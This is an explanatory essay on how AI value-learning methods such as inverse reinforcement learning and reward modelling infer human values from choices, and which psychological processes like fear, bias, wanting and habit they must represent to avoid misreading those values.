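# Which psychological processes an AI system must represent to model human values

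## How AI systems infer values from human choices

Value learning is the effort to build AI systems that infer what people value from data about them, instead of pursuing a goal that a designer wrote down in advance. The data can be actions (the routes drivers take), comparisons (which of two answers a person prefers) or written principles. People produce this data through some mixture of feeling, habit, memory, belief and reasoning, so a system has to make assumptions about that mixture to infer their values. These assumptions make up the system's human model. If they do not match how people decide, the model is misspecified, and the system can infer the wrong values even from accurate data.

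A warehouse worker who sees a colleague carrying stock home might not report it for many reasons. She may be loyal to him. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* describes reporting as a conflict between loyalty to one's group and concerns such as fairness and care, which demand equal treatment for everyone. She may also be afraid. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* lists dismissal, unfair treatment and harassment by coworkers among the threats that keep employees quiet. Her fear would be reasonable, since harassment and mistreatment are the typical response to a report, according to *Reporting Misconduct of a Coworker to Protect a Patient*. But she may also believe that the company owes him wages, or that he is stealing to pay for a sick child's treatment. She may remember an earlier case in which management fired the wrong person. She may follow a rule against informing on people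 or have a habit of minding her own business, or it may never have occurred to her that she could report him.

The workers' records would look the same until the company opened an anonymous reporting line. Then the frightened worker might call it, the loyal one would not, and the one who had never thought of reporting would call only if somebody mentioned it to her.

### Actions, comparisons and written principles

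Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's actions to infer the reward function they seem to be pursuing. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and show that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics. When applied to drivers, a common version starts by guessing a weight for how much a driver cares about each feature of a route, such as its length or its hills. It works out which routes someone with those weights would take and compares the total mileage and hills on those routes with the totals for the routes the driver actually took. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process.

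Inferring values from choices can work very well. Rawat and Rust report that one system correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data it had not seen. Google Maps later applied the method to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Driving suits the method, though, because drivers mostly know the roads and what they want from them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person who already acts almost optimally, and they give the counterexample of someone who is still finding out which films they like. They prove that a system can identify the best option by assuming only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, but that under this assumption alone, no method can guarantee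 an accurate estimate of how much better that option is than the others.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to train reward models for language models from human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. They then train a language model to produce answers that score well. People only have to prefer the chosen answer to the alternative, so it may not be good or even correct.

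In Constitutional AI, a newer method from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, people write a list of principles. A language model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, and a model also picks which of two answers better fits a given principle. Those picks replace the human comparisons in the procedure above. In January 2026 Anthropic published a rewritten constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles, because it expects a model given the reasons to handle unforeseen situations better. Written principles leave out the worker's fear, since nobody would include fear of a manager as a principle. They also omit much about how people in a particular warehouse trade loyalty against honesty, so the system has to learn that from another source.

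### The noisy-choice rule

Reward models, and most modern inverse reinforcement learning, rely on one formula for how a person's scores turn into choices. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model when it describes comparisons between two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two options, and P is the probability that the person picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the person picks A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. In inverse reinforcement learning, the scores also include the later rewards the person can expect from acting now.

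A value learner applies the logistic choice formula in reverse to estimate values from choices. Suppose 100 workers witness the same theft and 75 stay silent. The formula gives 75% when the difference in value between silence and reporting is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1, so the learner infers that these workers value silence 1.1 more than reporting. But suppose the workers actually value reporting more, by 0.5, and fear of retaliation adds 1.6 to the pull of silence. The total is still 1.1, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases from these choices. If an anonymous reporting line then removes the fear, the share who stay silent falls to 38%, while the learner still predicts 75%.

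Taken literally, the rule implies that the mind gives each option one fixed score and that whatever the score does not explain is random error. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to understand this randomness. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option and looks erratic only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. In an early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, the person makes mistakes. Neither version accounts for an influence, such as fear in the warehouse, that pushes everyone the same way but is not part of what they value, so the formula counts that influence as value.

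*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the assumptions for comparison data and adds two more: preferences must be consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it must not matter who made the comparison. People violate both assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences are circular when a different attribute dominates each comparison, and that pairwise choices alone cannot be used to identify the kinds of annotators who made them, which requires people to rank three or more answers.

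*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when people's choices don't fit the rule a reward model assumes about how they choose, the model learns the closest set of preferences that the rule can express. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, and the data contain each pair equally often. The closest fit gives all three options the same score, so the reward model treats people as indifferent between the options even though they had a clear preference in each pair.

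Few specialists take the rule literally. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation and says it "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". That seems a fair defence of using the rule to predict which of two answers people will prefer in comparisons much like the training ones, but a weaker defence of using it to find out what they value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates identifying which values bear on a decision from estimating how a person ranks them, and observes that learned rewards generally have no explicit link to any particular human value. For example, a score of 1.1 for silence could reflect loyalty, fear or the needs of a sick child.

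### What the system is supposed to learn

Part of the confusion comes from the word "value". Lambert notes that it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers often use both senses without saying which they mean. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that definitions of that goal were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

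In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six possible targets for alignment. The warehouse example helps to distinguish them. The worker might ask an AI assistant to write up the monthly stock count, which is short because of the thefts.

- Instructions: the assistant does literally what she tells it to do. Gabriel's warning here is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
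- Expressed intentions: it does what she means by the request, perhaps a report that will satisfy her manager. Intentions can rest on false information, or be harmful.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers. She has kept quiet so far, so it plays down the shortfall. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, that those with little hope learn to want less, and that behaviour is silent about situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies. Many different reward functions also fit the same behaviour, a problem the next section takes up.
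- Informed or ideal preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and well informed, for instance if she knew that the reporting line really was anonymous. A rational and informed person can still want to hurt somebody.
- Interests: it does what is objectively good for her. But theft may be in the thief's interest, and that does not entitle him to steal.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Somebody then has to decide which principles, and whose.

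Gabriel favours the last of these, because moral principles can give some weight to what a person says and wants while setting limits on it. The choice of target also determines how much psychology a value learner needs to represent. A system that serves revealed preferences can treat fear and loyalty alike, since both influenced the worker's choice. One that serves informed preferences must separate her beliefs from her desires so that it can correct only the beliefs. One that aims at her values must also determine whether she would endorse her fear.

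### Judging an act and doing it

The worker might also sincerely say that people ought to report theft. Judgments about what is acceptable and decisions about what to do are different kinds of data, and they can conflict. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students written dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit several others, and asked after each whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. The students called the harm acceptable in 43% of their judgments and said they would do it in 51% of their decisions, so some said they would do what they had just called unacceptable.

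When the victim was a stranger, more people said they would inflict the harm (58%) than judged it acceptable (50%). When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, fewer said they would inflict it (30%) than judged it acceptable (38%). *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which closeness to the victim changed people's choices but had almost no effect on their judgments. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people might act differently in real situations. The finding still matters for value learning, because reward models are mostly trained on judgments, while inverse reinforcement learning infers values from decisions. Applied to the same people, the two methods could produce different estimates of how much family matters to them.

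Tassy and colleagues used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Much of the evidence in later sections comes from such dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes the best-known pair, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Accepting the harm because more people survive is the utilitarian response, and refusing it although more people die is the deontological response. These labels apply to the answers people give, whether or not they hold a moral theory.

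The dual-process account explains these answers as the result of a conflict between two kinds of mental process. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* describes these as a controlled, deliberate process that favours saving the many and an automatic, emotional one that favours not harming the one. Which process determines the answer depends on the situation and the person, including how directly the person must inflict the harm (a push is more direct than a lever), what they personally stand to gain or lose, and how much they tend to deliberate.

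People's answers to moral dilemmas are not a direct measure of their values. People with strong psychopathic traits give more utilitarian responses, and Gawronski and Ng think it unlikely that they care more about human welfare. They probably mind causing harm less. The classic dilemmas also tie the utilitarian response to acting and the deontological one to doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening seems to be following a moral norm. To separate these influences, Gawronski and Ng use four versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting does more good than harm or the reverse, and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. From the answers, they separately estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for inaction. When the same people took the test again a month later, the first two estimates were fairly stable (correlations of 0.81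 and 0.84). The preference for inaction was much less stable (0.41), partly because the test measures it less reliably.

A learner with only the noisy-choice rule would reduce all three to one score for pushing the man and one for leaving him alone, just as it reduced the warehouse worker's loyalty and fear to a single number, 1.1. Including every known mental process in the human model is not an easy solution, because each one adds quantities that the learner must estimate from the same limited record of choices. The question is therefore which of the processes linking values to choices the model must include, and which it can safely leave out.

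## What it means to say that a process must be represented

Whether a value learner must represent fear, habit or memory depends on what people will use it for. The warehouse company might only want to know how many thefts its workers will report next year. For that, it needs only an outcome model, which predicts which option people pick without claiming to follow the steps in their thinking. If 75 of 100 witnesses stayed silent last year and nothing has changed since, it is sensible to forecast that 75 of the next 100 will stay silent, however they decide. A process model, which tries to match the steps in a person's thinking, would be worth building for this purpose only if it forecast better.

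An outcome model can forecast the frightened worker's choices perfectly and still be inadequate for other uses. An assistant that advises her has to distinguish what she values from what fear makes her do, so it needs a correct account of how the two combine to produce her silence. If the company then opens an anonymous reporting line, the assistant also needs to know which parts of that account still hold in a situation she has never faced. If it makes decisions on her behalf, she may want it to decide for reasons she recognises as hers, which means weighing what she weighs and truthfully telling her that it did.

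### The same behaviour fits opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's values cannot be separated from their errors using behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, mistakes included. The learner sees only the actions and must infer both.

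Take a worker with two possible actions, staying silent and reporting, who stays silent. At least three explanations fit:

- She values silence at 1 and reporting at 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest value. She is a rational pursuer of a reward function R.
- She values silence at −1 and reporting at 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest value. She is a perfectly perverse pursuer of −R.
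- She values both at 0, and her planner produces silence whatever she values. She has no goal, only a fixed policy.

Watching the worker for longer cannot establish that fear kept her quiet. Suppose the company opens the anonymous line and she reports. Fear would explain the change, but so would other accounts. A rational worker might value silence when there is no line and reporting when there is one. A perverse worker, who acts against her own values, might have exactly the opposite values. A worker without goals might follow a fixed rule to stay silent without the line and report with it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and even then it cannot rule out any of these three explanations. The learner can infer fear only by assuming that the line changes what she risks but not what she wants, which is sensible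 but cannot be established from her behaviour.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

1. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
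2. A few extra lines turn that program into any of the three explanations above. For the rational worker, the lines are "give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. The explanation most people would accept, in which she wants thefts reported but fears retaliation, also has to specify how strong the fear is and when it takes hold, which makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's own example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
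4. Even if the accepted explanation were the shortest, reversing the sign of both its parts would add almost nothing to its length. The reversed version fits just as well, and according to it she wants the opposite.

The third step is a conjecture. The others hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and the fourth alone is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity. The mistake could also cause a large loss. Suppose an assistant must help the worker either to report or to keep quiet, and the wrong kind of help causes her a loss of 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to one half, and a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow from earlier work shows that, without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee less than half the worst possible loss.

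People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Knowledge of someone's thinking can also help. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Anyone who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner would know what she wanted. But they would first have to know which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob.

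### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested an obvious reply: let the data show how people fall short. They simulated people walking around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people were short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network then had to learn both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. To score a method, the researchers worked out how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the goals that the method had inferred. They also checked how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. These are the results for simulated people who were in fact rational:

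| Method | Reward earned from the inferred goals | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no assumption about rationality | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network that starts as a rational planner, then adapts | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes rationality | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The model that predicted best was almost useless for inferring what people wanted, while the worst predictor inferred it best. This clearly shows that a good outcome model can fail to separate values from errors. Prediction scores are low partly because several moves are often equally good.

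Across all the simulated people, the network that started out rational earned 86% of the available reward, compared with 80% for assuming that everyone was noisily rational and 67% for assuming perfect rationality. Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones. When the researchers' assumption was right, though, the exact planner did better than any network, because the networks planned imprecisely. Better networks should narrow that gap, but they would still need a starting assumption. The method also supposes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on people's shortcomings generally treated their way of choosing as fixed over time, which poorly describes anyone who is still learning.

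Building a specific bias into a model of a person works well if it is the bias the person has. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system that attributed this to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, someone who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward because the large one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

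A system can have an assumption that nobody deliberately chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models differ systematically in how highly they score words related to freedom and success, and words related to love and family. A plausible explanation is that human comparisons leave much of the scoring undetermined, and what the language model learned in pretraining determines the rest.

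### How far a small mistake misleads

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny difference between assumed and real behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. But their proof places the difference at exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which would be very unlikely in practice.

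The encouraging result requires people's choices to respond to rewards in an orderly way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between assumed and real behaviour

where c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model of them became more accurate, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. That is good news, although the learner had only one number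 to find (the position of the landing pad), which leaves little room for the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank courses of action in opposite orders. Their own measure of distance is zero only when two reward functions rank every course of action the same way. By this measure, a mistake about how random people's choices are does no harm, because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor. But a very small mistake about how much people discount the future, or about how the world responds to their actions, can ruin the inference.

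A small error about how much a person discounts the future can greatly distort the rewards a learner infers. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A person who values the next step at 99% of the present one counts that penalty as 990 when she enters, so a bonus of 990 cancels it and neither affects her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that even a learner with a perfect model of the person cannot detect cancelling amounts of this kind. If the learner wrongly assumes 98%, a bonus of 980 seems to cancel the penalty, so the learner may include both without fitting the data any worse. At the person's actual discount rate, each visit is then a net loss of 10 points, which would outweigh genuine rewards of 1 or 2.

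The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest behavioural gap that a mistake about discounting can cause. With four actions, rewards no greater than 1 and the discount factors above, it comes to 400, which is far too loose to guarantee anything. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case, which real people may seldom come near. Still, their work partly answers the question of which processes matter. A learner can tolerate errors about how erratic people are, but it should be careful with anything that affects their patience or their beliefs about what will happen.

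### Extending values to new situations

Before aeroplanes, American law held that a landowner also controlled the space above the land, without limit. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, asks how a value learner would have interpreted this rule once people could fly. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A system that had recorded the preference for unlimited ownership, but not the reasons behind it, could not have inferred that the change would be acceptable.

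Economists often treat preferences as black boxes: given a person and some options, the box returns a choice. Sotala has other complaints about this practice. It has no place for a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. It ignores the difference between wanting something and liking it, which depend on separate processes in the brain, and it cannot describe how values change. In one test, children receive the treats from whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and end up with two, although they understand the rule. A black box would record a preference for fewer treats. (Sotala's own definition of values, which relies on feeling, belongs to the next section.)

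In the landowner example, the learner needs to know the purpose that control of the air served, such as privacy or the use of the land. People might simply state that purpose, so the example does not show that a learner must copy the steps of anyone's thinking. In other cases, the missing information is about what goes on in someone's head. Suppose a report leads to an investigation half the time and to retaliation half the time. A frightened worker values an investigation at 2 and retaliation at −4, so reporting is worth −1 to her on average. Her loyal colleague dislikes reporting itself and values either outcome at −1. If silence is worth 0 to both of them, both stay silent. If the anonymous line then cuts the chance of retaliation to 10%, reporting is worth 1.4 to the frightened worker and still −1 to the loyal one.

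In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that with the standard models such ambiguity is harmless as long as the system uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but they can't guarantee this for new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the point to beliefs: behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works, so several actions may remain possible once circumstances change.

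A system can also create new situations by pursuing the values it has inferred. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a part that tracks what people find acceptable and a part that only correlated with it in the training data. A language model trained to maximise the reward will give answers that score highly on either part. In one of the paper's examples, training on a reward that had looked accurate makes the model's answers less acceptable to people. Even a company that only wants good predictions may therefore need to know why people chose as they did, if it plans to optimise for what it learns.

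### Reasons that people recognise as theirs

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many people prefer to use and delegate to AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information and can truthfully explain its reasoning. They say this is particularly so when the stakes are high, and that some people may trust no other kind of AI to act on their behalf. They surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded the eight who took the least or most time. The researchers described three kinds of AI to participants and told them to assume that all three were equally accurate. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained them accurately, and it reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person.

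Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. A single imagined situation was enough for a yes, so their choices for 16 specific tasks are more informative. A clear majority preferred human-like reasoning for five of the tasks, including advice on moral dilemmas, decisions about bail and the allocation of scarce medical treatment. People tended to prefer the foreign reasoning for fixing software and spotting fraud, and the unexplained system for weather forecasts. For self-driving cars and kidney transplants, over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter rated this very desirable.

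The wording probably helped, because most people would choose a "thoughtful, informed person" over something foreign, and a thoughtful person may not think as they do. Participants also rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in high-stakes and low-stakes decisions. Deciding as the participant would was rated 0.37 points higher for high-stakes decisions on a scale of 0 to 5, the smallest increase of the five. A clear explanation was rated 0.80 points higher, and correcting the participant's own biases 0.76. So people want AI to share their reasoning, but when a decision is serious they seem to care even more about understanding it and being protected from their own mistakes.

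In an experiment, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*) separated reasons from decisions. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, someone who puts family first might be choosing between a promotion and more time with her children. One adviser tells her to keep the family time because being present matters. A second gives the same advice, but because it leaves her free for a bigger job later. A third tells her to take the promotion because the money will support her family. Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their reasons but recommended the other decision, 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

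The researchers inferred which decision each participant favoured from the questionnaire, so some may have wanted the "opposing" advice. The preference for advisers who shared a participant's reasons also weakened when participants thought about using the same advisers for new tasks, and no adviser was consistently the favourite. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

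Keswani and colleagues suggest that when people judge whether a model's reasons match their own, they mostly look for the factors they consciously weigh, which are much easier to model than the workings of the brain. The way those factors combine can matter too. Engineers often fit models that add up points for each factor, while many interviewees described rules with cut-offs, such as ignoring an age difference unless it is large. People tolerate only some differences from their own reasoning. Military medics said they would hand treatment decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, but medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to rely on a colleague who put his own side's patients first.

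### The argument for representing processes

The general argument has four premises:

1. A value learner can get from behaviour to values only by assuming something about how values produce behaviour.
2. Different assumptions can fit the same behaviour and yield different values.
3. Some of the mental processes that produce people's behaviour push it systematically away from what they value.
4. The system will use the inferred values for something that a wrong inference would spoil, such as giving advice or acting in new situations.

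So the system's assumptions must cover any process whose omission would change the inferred values enough to matter for that use. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports the first two premises. The third is a psychological claim that needs separate evidence for each process. The fourth is sometimes false. Skalse and Abate note that a system that only imitates an expert does not need to infer the expert's true goals, as long as the goals it infers help it imitate. The argument therefore does not justify representing every process psychologists have discovered.

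Many machine-learning researchers would reply that a model with enough data needs no knowledge of processes, which is right for forecasting under stable conditions but only half right for values. A model trained on a vast record of what people do, say and regret would learn that frightened workers keep quiet and later wish they had spoken up, without being given a theory of fear. But an expression of regret is also behaviour, and a perfectly perverse person would produce it too, so it does not settle what the workers value. Training on such a record can also make a model wrong about values. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models imitate human behaviour even where it is no guide to what people prefer.

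But once a system assumes that people are usually sincere about their regrets, or usually act somewhat sensibly, it can learn most of the rest from data. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, one general assumption of that kind raised the average score from under 3% to 86%. So engineers may not need to write down a list of biases. A network that learned about fear from examples could still represent it in the sense that matters here, if its forecast of what the worker would do changed with the risk of retaliation while its estimate of what she valued stayed the same.

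Representing a process in a model of people is also different from running it in the AI itself. An assistant that represents the graduate student's optimism about deadlines would tell him to start earlier, but if it ran the same process, it would underestimate the work along with him. Representing the process is enough for predicting choices, separating values from errors and extending values to new situations.

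Giving people reasons they recognise is different, because a truthful explanation has to describe what led to the decision. If a system tells the worker that it weighed her loyalty but reached its answer another way, the explanation is false. That is a reason for the AI to reproduce some of her thinking, though probably only the part she would endorse. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says she values varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They propose showing her the conflict and asking whether the system should change its model of her or she should change her decision.

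## Reward, feeling and habit

The human brain constantly evaluates things in several ways. It responds to food and pain, predicts which situations will lead to them, and attaches good or bad feelings to ideas. These evaluations often conflict, which makes a person's values harder for an AI system to learn than if the brain had a single signal for them. Researchers disagree about which of these evaluations, if any, the system should treat as the person's values.

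### Reward, learned value, wanting and liking

In reinforcement learning, reward is the immediate payoff from an event. Learned value is the total future reward that a person or animal has come to expect from a situation or an act. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The mouse learns from a prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it got:

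prediction error = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is the reward and V is a learned value. If the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1 and the value of the sound goes up. Once the mouse fully expects the cheese, the error is zero. Recordings from monkeys fit this rule well. As Cushman (2013) describes, neurons that release dopamine fired at first when the monkeys received juice. After the monkeys had learned that a visual cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead.

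Wanting is the pull towards something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Sotala relies on work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who compared wanting to appetite or craving and liking to how good food tastes. Some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse. Rats normally dislike and avoid very salty water. When researchers deprive them of salt, the rats start to want the salty water before they have tasted it in that state, so they cannot yet have learned that they now enjoy it.

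In addiction, all of these can differ. A smoker may crave cigarettes (wanting), get little pleasure from them (liking) and wish he could stop (considered judgment). Nicotine still produces a strong reward signal in him, and the sight of a packet has a high learned value. A system that inferred his values from his purchases would mostly recover the wanting, and an assistant built on it would keep supplying him with cigarettes. Reward can also differ from wanting in someone who isn't addicted. A person who has never tried heroin may not want any, even though it would probably produce a very strong reward signal in her.

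### Innate rewards as the target

One proposal is to focus on the rewards the smoker was born with and set aside everything he has learned, including his craving. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) assesses this proposal, defining a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat some things as good and others as bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social contact are positive, while injury and illness are negative. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not included, because people have to learn to value them. The proposal is attractive because the reward function is more fundamental than a person's other values, which grew out of it and depend on circumstances, such as whether the person ever tried a cigarette.

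Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly on the reward function would be good for the person living it. Such a life might be quite good. It would have plenty of food and little pain, and it would include friends if social reward requires real friendships. Progress in learning may also be rewarding in itself, so the life would probably include knowledge and skill.

But the brain generates its own reward signals, so a life of electrical brain stimulation might score higher than one with friends in it. If reward is the same thing as pleasure, life in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies simulated experiences, might also get a top score. Many philosophers think that would not be a good life. Butlin also worries that people seem to learn values through several systems. If those systems use different reward functions, there is no single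 function to recover.

De Font-Reaulx adds that if people ultimately pursued only innate rewards, science and love would be mere means to food, sex and safety. He also rejects the idea that reward consists in achieving learned goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, because learning a goal already requires some standard of success.

His own answer is that a reward signal is evidence about what he calls basic value, the quantity that a mind tries to estimate and pursue. Light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but people do not see distances in order to get light on their retinas. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, because she has more evidence about its basic value. The smoker's nicotine signal would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

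This explains why people can resist a craving, but it gives a value learner little to check its estimates against. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in motivation. He says we could fully explain a man's pursuit of holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. He also accepts that learning fails when the signal is systematically misleading, as when sugar tastes good to someone whose basic value is healthy eating. The learner would therefore have to decide that the taste of sugar is misleading and that the calorie label is informative. That is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot supply assumptions of this kind.

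### Values as things learned from reward

Sotala defines values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that she comes to value the concepts and the situations for their own sake. He treats affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept, as one way the brain stores its value function, which gives each situation a learned value. The philosopher Julia Haas similarly argues that the mind assigns value to abstractions such as equality and justice as well as to food and fire, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*.

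In one survey that Sotala cites, the feelings that American adults associated with nuclear power predicted their support for it, independently of their general worldview. Feelings also spread from one thing to others associated with it, as learned values would be expected to. Someone who was assaulted on a particular street may come to fear the thought of walking there. A person who avoids zoos because of the snakes may start to dread any occasion when somebody might suggest going to one.

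To use this definition, a system would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and rank outcomes by that map. It would also judge its own actions by the map, so if she would hate the idea of an AI rewriting her brain to make her easier to please, the system would rule that out.

The definition handles the smoker fairly well because Sotala gives priority to liking over wanting. He admits that this choice rests on an intuition and needs more investigation. He also concedes that his account does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and that it would not have predicted the utilitarian responses of less emotional people. The feelings also depend on context. A woman walking home at night may find a route unpleasant even though she enjoys it at noon. A learner needs to know which feeling to count, and it can't work this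 out from the feelings alone.

This dependence on context is central to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Each influence, or shard, grows out of past rewards. For example, a friend's smile is a reward that strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, the resulting shard pushes the person to spend time with them again.

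On this theory, reward shapes what people value but is not itself what they value. The friendship shard favours plans that lead to the friend, so it would weigh against a plan to stay at home and stimulate the brain's reward circuits. The theory also explains why a smoker might take a longer way home to avoid the tobacconist. When he chooses his route, his concern for his health is active and steers him away from a place where the craving would take over.

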